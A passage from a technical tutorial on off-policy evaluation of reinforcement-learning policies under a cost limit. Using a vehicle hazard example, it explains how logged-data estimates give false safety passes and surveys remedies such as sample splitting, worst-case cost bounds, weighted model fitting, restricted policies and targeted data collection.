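The usual remedy for selection bias is to split the log. The search uses one half, and the organisation checks the chosen policy on the other. Each half contains half as much data, so the standard deviation of each cost estimate rises from 0.01 to about 0.014. With 20 unsafe policies, at least one passes on the first half about 80% of the time. The chosen policy then has an 8% chance of passing on the second half, because its luck on the first half has no effect there. The overall chance of a false pass is therefore about 6%, compared with 37% when the search and the check use the same log.

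This works only if the organisation does not use the second half of the data to choose the policy. If the chosen policy fails and the organisation tests others in turn on the same half, it is using that half to choose the policy too.

Splitting the log does not remove errors that both halves share. Write the estimated cost of policy $j$ as

$$\hat J_j = J_j + b_j + e_j,$$

where $b_j$ is the model's systematic error and $e_j$ is the random error of one sample. The search favours policies for which either error is strongly negative. On new data, the random error is drawn afresh and averages zero, but the systematic error stays the same. If the errors of the 20 unsafe policies were entirely systematic, any policy that passed on the first half would also pass on the second, and the chance of a false pass would still be 37%.

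Fitting a new cost model to the second half of the data does not necessarily help, because the same method can produce the same error. A model too coarse to distinguish fast from slow driving in a hazard will miss the difference in both halves. Missing cost records also cause the same error in both halves. Chittepu and colleagues' safety test for language models has a related weakness, because it uses held-out prompts but relies on the cost model used in training.

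Exact importance weights would remove the model's systematic error on average, but each half of the log may still lack the rare event. Suppose an organisation splits 10,000 episodes into two halves and uses the doubly robust estimate on each, searching for a policy with the first half and checking it with the second. Each half has a 61% chance of containing no costly event. If the first half contains none, the organisation chooses the fast policy, and if the second half also contains none, the policy passes the check. Both happen in 37% of logs, the same false pass rate as a single check on the whole log.

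## How can a false pass be detected or prevented?

A second check can repeat the mistake of the first if both rely on the same kind of log. An analyst can still look for signs that a pass depends on truncated weights or a few records. The organisation can also change the estimate, the candidate or the data so that missing evidence no longer makes the candidate look safe.

### The average weight and the effective sample size

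Exact importance weights average 1, because the logging probabilities cancel and the candidate's probabilities add up to 1 in every situation. Truncation lowers this average. In the hazard example, a cap of 10 reduces it to 0.0002 × 10 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.992.

The gap is only 0.008, but all the lost weight belongs to fast hazards, where the cost model's predictions are 4 too low. The doubly robust estimate is therefore too low by 0.008 × 4 = 0.032, which is 64% of the true cost. To judge how much a gap matters, the analyst needs to know how wrong the cost model could be for the records that lost weight.

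The average weight is also noisy. In logs of 10,000 episodes, exact weights have an average with a standard deviation of 0.007, so 0.992 could easily occur without any cap. An analyst who knows the logging probabilities can calculate the gap for a cap of $M$ more reliably by averaging

$$\sum_a \max\big(0,\ \pi(a \mid x) - M\,\mu(a \mid x)\big)$$

over the logged situations. This is 1 − 10 × 0.02 = 0.8 in a hazard and 0 elsewhere, so the average is again 0.008. But it now depends on about 100 logged hazards instead of two fast ones.

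The average weight can also reveal wrong logging probabilities. For example, the mistaken weight of 20 from earlier gives an average of 0.994 instead of 1. But errors in opposite directions can cancel out. In the earlier example with ice and dry roads, the wrong weights of 20 and 80 still give an overall average of 1.

Another common check is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

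which is the number of equally weighted records that would give an average about as precise. It equals $n$ when all weights are the same and 1 when a single record has all the weight.

| Fast hazards in a log of 10,000 episodes | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 2, uncapped | 6,711 |
| 2, capped at 10 | 9,743 |
| 1, uncapped | 7,984 |
| 0 | 9,900 |

All four numbers look good, and the log with no evidence about fast hazards has the highest. The formula ignores costs, so it mostly counts the 9,900 episodes without a hazard, which have a weight of 1 and contain no information about the danger. The effective sample size of the uncapped log with two fast hazards is 2 when calculated for the hazards alone. This version is much more useful, but the analyst has to know which situations could be costly.

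### Residuals and the effect of the cap

A residual is the recorded cost minus the predicted cost. The faulty model's residuals average only 0.0008 over the whole log. They average 0.08 among hazards and 4 among fast hazards, which are the records with a weight of 50. Grouping residuals by both situation and weight therefore reveals an error that is hard to see in the overall average. It would also reveal the problem in the ice example, where the residuals average 4 for records with a weight of 20 and −4 for those with a weight of 80.

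The difficulty is collecting enough records. The cost of a fast hazard has a standard deviation of 5, so an average residual of 4 is at least two standard errors from zero only with seven or more fast hazards. Collecting that many again takes about 35,000 episodes.

An analyst who caps the weights can also raise the cap in steps and check whether the estimate rises. In the hazard example, the average estimate with a cap of $M$ is 0.01 + 0.0008$M$ up to a cap of 50, so it rises from 0.018 at a cap of 10 to 0.034 at 30 and 0.05 at 50. A rising estimate indicates that the cost model underestimates the cost of the most heavily weighted records.

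An estimate that rises with the cap is a good reason to distrust a pass obtained with a low cap, but a flat or falling estimate does not support the pass. About 37% of logs with 5,000 episodes contain no fast hazard, so the estimate stays at 0.01 whatever the cap. Another 24% contain fast hazards but none with a cost, and the estimate falls as the cap rises. The estimate rises only if the log contains a costly event, which happens in 39% of logs.

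### What a coverage test can show

A 95% confidence interval around a doubly robust estimate contains the true value 95% of the time only if the estimate's bias is small compared with its standard error. For a one-sided upper bound on cost, a downward bias of one standard error reduces coverage from 95% to 74%, and a bias of two standard errors reduces it to 36%.

*On nearly assumption-free tests of nominal confidence interval coverage for causal parameters* (Liu, Mukherjee and Robins, 2019) presents tests that can show that a confidence interval falls short of its stated coverage. The tests need only the data and the two fitted models' predictions, so a critic can apply them to someone else's analysis without knowing how the models work.

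One test uses pairs of records to estimate the bias. Suppose that, in a given situation, the outcome model is wrong by $e_b$ and the model of the logging probability is wrong by $e_p$. The bias depends on the average of $e_b e_p$. Multiplying a single record's outcome and action residuals doesn't isolate this product, because the noise in the two residuals can be correlated. But if the analyst multiplies the outcome residual from one record by the action residual from another record in the same situation, the noise averages out and leaves $e_b e_p$. Real situations rarely repeat exactly, so the test uses a chosen set of functions to describe which situations are similar. It can estimate only the part of the bias that those functions capture.

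Finding a large bias is strong evidence against the interval, but if the test finds none, there may still be bias that the functions miss. Liu and colleagues prove that without assumptions about how smooth or simple the true relationships are, no test can reliably detect every such bias, however large the sample. A passed test is therefore not evidence that the interval has its stated coverage.

For some quantities, a failed test can show directly that the interval is wrong, because the bias is an average of squared errors, which cannot cancel. But the bias of an expected cost comes from products of two different errors, and these can cancel between situations. For quantities like this, Liu and colleagues can prove an interval wrong only by assuming that the measurable and unmeasurable parts of the bias do not almost exactly cancel.

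Without that assumption, they can still test the analyst's justification. Analysts often argue that the product of the two models' root mean squared errors is small, and that the bias must be small too because it cannot exceed that product. A test can show that the product is too large for this argument to work, although the bias may still be small. In *Assumption-lean falsification tests of rate double-robustness of double-machine-learning estimators* (Liu, Mukherjee and Robins, 2023), the same researchers give further tests of whether the product is small enough, which also aren't guaranteed to detect every failure.

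These tests would help little with the vehicle. Every logged hazard provides an action residual, but only the two or so where the vehicle went fast provide a cost residual for going fast. Most of the theory also assumes a much larger set of records that list only the situations. Most importantly, the tests check for bias, and the doubly robust estimate with exact weights is unbiased but still gives a false pass in 61% of logs with 5,000 episodes.

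### Charging the worst possible cost

If an analyst cannot prove by checking the log that the truncated part is harmless, they can assume that it has the highest possible cost. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2013) takes this approach to predicting the effect of changes to an advertising system.

Let $\bar w = \min(w, M)$ be the capped weight and $c_{\max}$ the highest possible cost. The true expected cost has two parts:

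$$J = \mathbb{E}[\bar w\,c] + \mathbb{E}[(w-\bar w)\,c].$$

The log gives a fairly stable estimate of the first part. In the second, no cost exceeds $c_{\max}$ and exact weights average 1, so

$$J \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\bar w\,c] + c_{\max}\big(1-\mathbb{E}[\bar w]\big).$$

In the hazard example with a cap of 10, the bound is 0.01 + 10 × 0.008 = 0.09. This is above both the true cost of 0.05 and the limit of 0.03, so the organisation refuses the candidate. Bottou and colleagues trim the heaviest records instead of capping them, which would give a slightly looser bound of 0 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.10.

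An analyst can apply the same charge to the doubly robust estimate. The model already predicts a cost of 1 for the lost weight, so the charge is the remaining 9. The result is 0.018 + 9 × 0.008 = 0.09, the same as before.

The charge works even when the log contains no costly event, whereas a bound based on the observed spread does not. In a log with 5,000 episodes and 50 hazards, the known logging probabilities give a lost weight of 0.008 and a charge of 0.08, regardless of the costs in the log.

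The bound would also reject a harmless candidate. If going fast never caused any harm, the bound with a cap of 10 would still be 0.08. Even with no allowance for sampling noise, the harmless candidate would pass only if the cap were at least 35. Raising the cap reduces the charge but increases the noise. With 10,000 episodes, raising it from 10 to 50 reduces the charge from 0.08 to zero but increases the standard error from 0.01 to 0.05.

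Bottou and colleagues use this trade-off to decide what data to collect next. If most of the uncertainty comes from the charge, the log contains too few examples of the candidate's actions, and the organisation should change how it collects data. If most comes from sampling noise, the organisation should collect more data in the same way. Their full interval allows for noise in both the weighted costs and the average weight.

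They tested the approach on 22 million Bing search result pages, for which the system had randomly varied the thresholds that decide which advertisements appear most prominently. They estimated the effect of lowering the thresholds by about 18%, and the estimates closely matched the results on a separate set of pages where Bing had made that change. The estimates became much more uncertain for larger changes that fell outside the range of the random variation. This is good evidence that the method works when an organisation has deliberately randomised its actions, though it may work less well for crashes, which are far rarer than clicks and advertisements.

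Their threshold rule does not suit the vehicle. It sets the threshold at the fifth-largest weight in the data and keeps only smaller weights. In a log with two fast hazards, the fifth-largest weight is 1, so the rule would discard every episode without a hazard and produce a useless bound of 10. They note that, strictly, the theory requires choosing the threshold before looking at the data.

The bound assumes a known maximum cost, complete cost records and exact weights, though it tolerates some errors in the weights. For example, if the analyst uses a weight of 20 instead of 50 without a cap, the logged weights average 0.994, and the bound is 0.02 + 10 × 0.006 = 0.08. But if other weights are too large, the average can return to 1, which removes the added 0.06 from the bound.

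### Fitting the cost model to the candidate's actions

An analyst can also reduce the cost model's error directly by fitting the model with more weight on the records that matter most under the candidate. The fit multiplies the squared error for record $i$ by $w_i$ or $w_i^2$.

With the earlier four pseudo-records, counting the single real fast hazard 50 times raises the average prediction from 1 to 50 × 5 / 54, or about 4.6. This raises the model's estimate to 0.046. Weighting also helps a model too coarse to distinguish fast from slow driving. Slow hazards get zero weight, so the model's prediction for hazards rises from 0.1 to 5 on average.

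But the weighted model is much noisier. With one fast hazard in the log, it predicts about 9.3 if that event was costly and 0 if it was not. Weighting removes the shrinkage but doesn't add records, so a log without a costly event still produces a false pass. Wrong weights would also introduce the same error into both the cost model and the correction term.

Su and colleagues compared several ways of weighting records in the fit, using 108 test conditions built from nine classification data sets. MRDR ("more robust doubly robust") uses weights designed to reduce the variance of the doubly robust estimate. The table shows in how many conditions each fit was statistically as good as the best one for that estimate.

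| How the fit weights each record | Model alone | Doubly robust | Doubly robust with reduced weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 47 | 86 | 44 |
| By $w$ | 45 | 90 | 35 |
| By $w^2$ | 41 | 85 | 62 |
| MRDR | 11 | 65 | 18 |

The choice made little difference to the standard doubly robust estimate, except that MRDR did worse. When the estimate used reduced weights, fitting by $w^2$ was clearly best, probably because reducing the weights makes the estimate depend more on the model in heavily weighted cases, so the model has to be accurate there. These results support fitting by $w^2$ when an analyst intends to truncate or shrink the weights. However, the comparison used mean squared error, which ignores the direction of the error, and the best settings for the reduced weights came from the test results.

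Giving costly records extra weight makes the model overestimate cost, which is the safer error under a cap. For example, if each costly record counts five times, the average cost of a fast hazard with equal numbers of costly and harmless records becomes 50/6, or about 8.3. The extra weight doesn't help the model predict the cost of an event that never occurred in the log.

### Assuming a cost for actions missing from the log

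If the logging policy never took an action, the analyst needs another source for its cost. The cautious choice is to assume the highest possible cost, which gives the vehicle 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. A less extreme choice is to ask experts what would have happened.

*CANDOR* (Mandyam, Tang and colleagues, 2024) studies how to combine such expert judgements with a log of medical decisions. For some logged patients, an expert estimates the outcome of a treatment the patient did not receive. An analyst can use these estimates to fit the outcome model, as extra records in the correction term, or both.

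Using the experts' judgements only to fit the model is safest when the logging probabilities are known and the log covers every action the candidate would take. The correction term then contains only real outcomes, so it removes the experts' errors on average. In the other two versions, those errors remain in the estimate. Experiments on simulated tasks and hospital records also favoured using the judgements only in the model.

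In the vehicle example, suppose experts assess every slow hazard and say that going fast would have cost 2, when the true average is 5. If the correction term gives real and imagined outcomes equal weight, 98% of its evidence about going fast comes from the experts. The estimate is then too low by 0.01 × 0.98 × 3 = 0.029, and the candidate gets a false pass at about 0.021. If the experts' figures affect only the model, the estimate averages 0.05.

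The estimate still varies greatly between logs. Suppose the experts are pessimistic and the model predicts 8. With 5,000 episodes, the model's estimate is 0.08, but a single harmless fast hazard subtracts 50 × 8 / 5,000 = 0.08 and cancels it. About 37% of logs still give a false pass, compared with 61% when the model predicts 1.

Mandyam and colleagues acknowledge that no method can reliably evaluate a treatment that the log does not contain. For such an action, the assumed cost determines whether the policy passes. An analyst can at least report the cost at which the result changes. The vehicle passes if going fast in a hazard costs 3 or less on average and fails if it costs more, so a reader can see what they must assume to accept a pass.

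### Restricting the candidate to well-logged actions

An organisation can cap the new policy's action probabilities instead of the weights in the estimate. If the new policy may take an action at most 10 times as often as the logging policy did, it can go fast in no more than 20% of hazards and has to go slowly in the rest.

This makes the capped calculation correct. The capped average of 0.01 was a false pass for a vehicle that always goes fast in hazards, but it is the true expected cost for a vehicle that goes fast in only 20% of them (0.01 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.01).

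The restriction can even remove the need to know how dangerous fast driving is. If every fast hazard had the maximum cost of 10, the restricted vehicle's expected cost from these hazards would be 0.02. With a log of 10,000 episodes, uncertainty about how common hazards are adds about 0.004. If the log shows no costs elsewhere, undetected rare ones could add about 0.003. The total is about 0.027, which is still within the limit of 0.03. The organisation can therefore deploy this policy, provided the maximum cost is right and the log records every cost.

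The disadvantage is that the organisation loses most of the new policy's intended benefit. If going fast turns out to be harmless, the vehicle has slowed down unnecessarily in 80% of hazards.

*Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* tries to relax such restrictions over several deployments. In a test that assigned labels to documents, a fifth of the 10,000 labels were new, meaning absent from the log. Two methods that relied on a learned reward model violated the safety requirement in all 30 runs, whichever of three logging policies had produced the data, while the method based on a high-confidence bound never violated it. That method used new labels in 9% of decisions with the worst logging policy and 1% with the best.

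Spreading the same amount of data over five deployments raised these shares to 11% and 2%. With the best logging policy, two of the 30 runs then broke the requirement. The improvement is modest. The requirement in the staged version also applies to the average over all deployments so far, so a later policy can fall below the required reward if earlier ones exceeded it.

The same rule would be dangerous for a cost limit. If the organisation ran the old policy and then the unsafe candidate for equally long, the average cost would be (0.001 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.0255, which is within the limit of 0.03, even though the candidate would exceed that limit the whole time it was in use.

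### Collecting data where costs are likely

The restricted vehicle also collects better data. It goes fast in 20% of hazards instead of 2%, so the weight for evaluating the original candidate falls from 50 to 5. Nine fast hazards would rule out a violation with 95% confidence if all were harmless. The restricted vehicle needs 4,500 episodes on average to produce that many, instead of 45,000.

Since fast driving is actually costly half the time, the chance of nine harmless events in a row is 0.2%. An organisation that stops after the first costly event would usually stop within two or three fast hazards. A random draw should decide when the vehicle goes fast. If a driver decides, they may avoid ice and leave the same gap in the new data as in the old.

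A simulator that can start directly in a hazard avoids the wait for one to occur. A hundred simulated trials of going fast in a hazard estimate the candidate's expected cost with a standard error of 0.01 × 5 / √100 = 0.005. The old log would need 500,000 episodes to contain 100 hazards in which the policy went fast. The simulated estimate is reliable only if the simulator reproduces the real costs.

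Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, study how to divide a fixed number of such trials between situations and actions. Their target is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result in the worst part of all runs, such as the worst 10%. If $\sigma_g$ measures how much the random outcomes of situation–action pair $g$ affect the final estimate, and the pair gets $n_g$ trials, the squared error is approximately

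$$\sum_g \frac{\sigma_g^2}{n_g}.$$

For a fixed total number of trials, this is smallest when each pair's share is proportional to $\sigma_g$. The method estimates each $\sigma_g$ from a pilot, a small preliminary set of trials, and then allocates the rest. In the hazard example, almost all the remaining trials would go to fast hazards, because no other pair's cost varies.

On CliffWalking, a standard task in which an agent must avoid falling off a cliff, the method's squared error was 41% lower than when trials were allocated by how often the policy visited each pair, and 76% lower than with complete runs that used the same number of steps. But when all pairs were equally important, the method had four to five times the error of equal allocation, because the pilot used part of the budget and its random errors distorted the allocation of the rest.

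A pilot can also miss the rare event that matters most. Suppose going fast in a hazard costs 100 in one case out of 20. A pilot of 10 trials has a 60% chance of missing that cost. If it does, the results show no variation, and the most dangerous action gets few further trials. Bourigault and colleagues saw similar failures in tests where language models repeatedly reviewed their answers to exam questions. With six calls per run, the method had 1.4 and 1.8 times the error of equal allocation for two of the six models.

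Their remedy is to average the pilot-based allocation with one based on how often the policy visits each pair. For the same two models, this reduced the error to less than a tenth of the error under equal allocation. It would protect the vehicle less, because hazards are rare under every policy and both allocations could give them few trials.

A cost limit also doesn't need a method designed for the tail. Bourigault and colleagues show that when failures are rarer than the chosen tail, the tail average depends only on the overall average. The candidate causes a costly event in 0.5% of episodes, so the worst 10% of episodes contain all of these events. The average cost in that tail is therefore the overall average divided by the tail's share of episodes, or 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5. Allocating trials to estimate the overall average is then equally good in theory and easier to learn. In tests on financial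 questions with rare errors, this approach beat the tail-based one in 15 of 16 comparisons.

Outside a simulator, collecting data can cause harm. In *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Liu and Zhang (2024) design a logging policy that makes the weighted estimate as precise as possible while keeping expected cost no higher than the candidate's. In grid navigation tasks, their policy had about 0.85 times the cost of running the candidate, compared with about 1.6 times for an earlier design that ignored safety. On five simulated robot tasks, their method matched the accuracy of 1,000 runs of the candidate at 25% to 57% lower total cost.

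This is useful when the candidate is expensive to test but acceptably safe. It is less suited to deciding whether the candidate is safe, because data collection may be as harmful as the candidate. For the vehicle, data collection could have an expected cost of 0.05 when the limit is 0.03. Chen and colleagues mention that a fixed limit is possible, but that there may be no policy that satisfies it.

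The method also learns its cost function from existing logs, so a log without violations could make a dangerous data-collecting policy look safe. If the log is too small, the paper recommends running the candidate instead, which an organisation should avoid if it suspects the candidate is unsafe. The paper's experiments estimated reward. If an analyst used the method to estimate cost, it would allow the data-collecting policy to skip actions whose cost is zero. A cost model that wrongly predicts zero for fast hazards would then keep them out of the new data as well.

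### Which remedy fits which cause

| Cause of the false pass | Remedy | What the remedy needs |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage or a coarse cost model | Fit the model with importance weights | Reliable weights and several records of the rare action |
| Truncated weights | Charge the highest possible cost for the lost weight | A known maximum cost and reliable weights |
| Wrong logging probabilities | Record the probabilities as the system acts | Control over future logging |
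| Relevant conditions missing from the log | Record them, or choose actions at random in new data | New data |
| Costly event too rare to appear | Restrict the candidate, or test the action directly | A safe alternative action, or a realistic simulator |
| Action never logged | Assume the highest possible cost, or forbid the action | A known maximum cost, or a safe alternative |
| Costs never recorded | Audit a random sample of episodes | An independent way to measure harm |
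| Policy selected for its low estimate | Check it on data not used in the search | Enough rare events in the new data |

Some logs cannot support a pass with any of these methods. An analyst can check for this by calculating the expected cost twice, once with the unknown quantities at their lowest plausible values and once at their highest. If the two results are on opposite sides of the limit, the log cannot show whether the constraint is satisfied. For a vehicle whose log contains no fast hazards, the expected cost could be anywhere from 0 to 0.1. That range would be enough to certify that the vehicle meets a limit of 0.12, but not a limit of 0.03.

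The evidence then supports only a refusal to certify, unless the organisation can restrict the candidate or collect new data. The same applies if nobody can put a maximum on the cost, or if the log misses an unknown share of the harm. A refusal does not mean the candidate is unsafe. The organisation can keep the old policy and state what evidence would change its decision, such as nine randomly assigned fast hazards without a cost.
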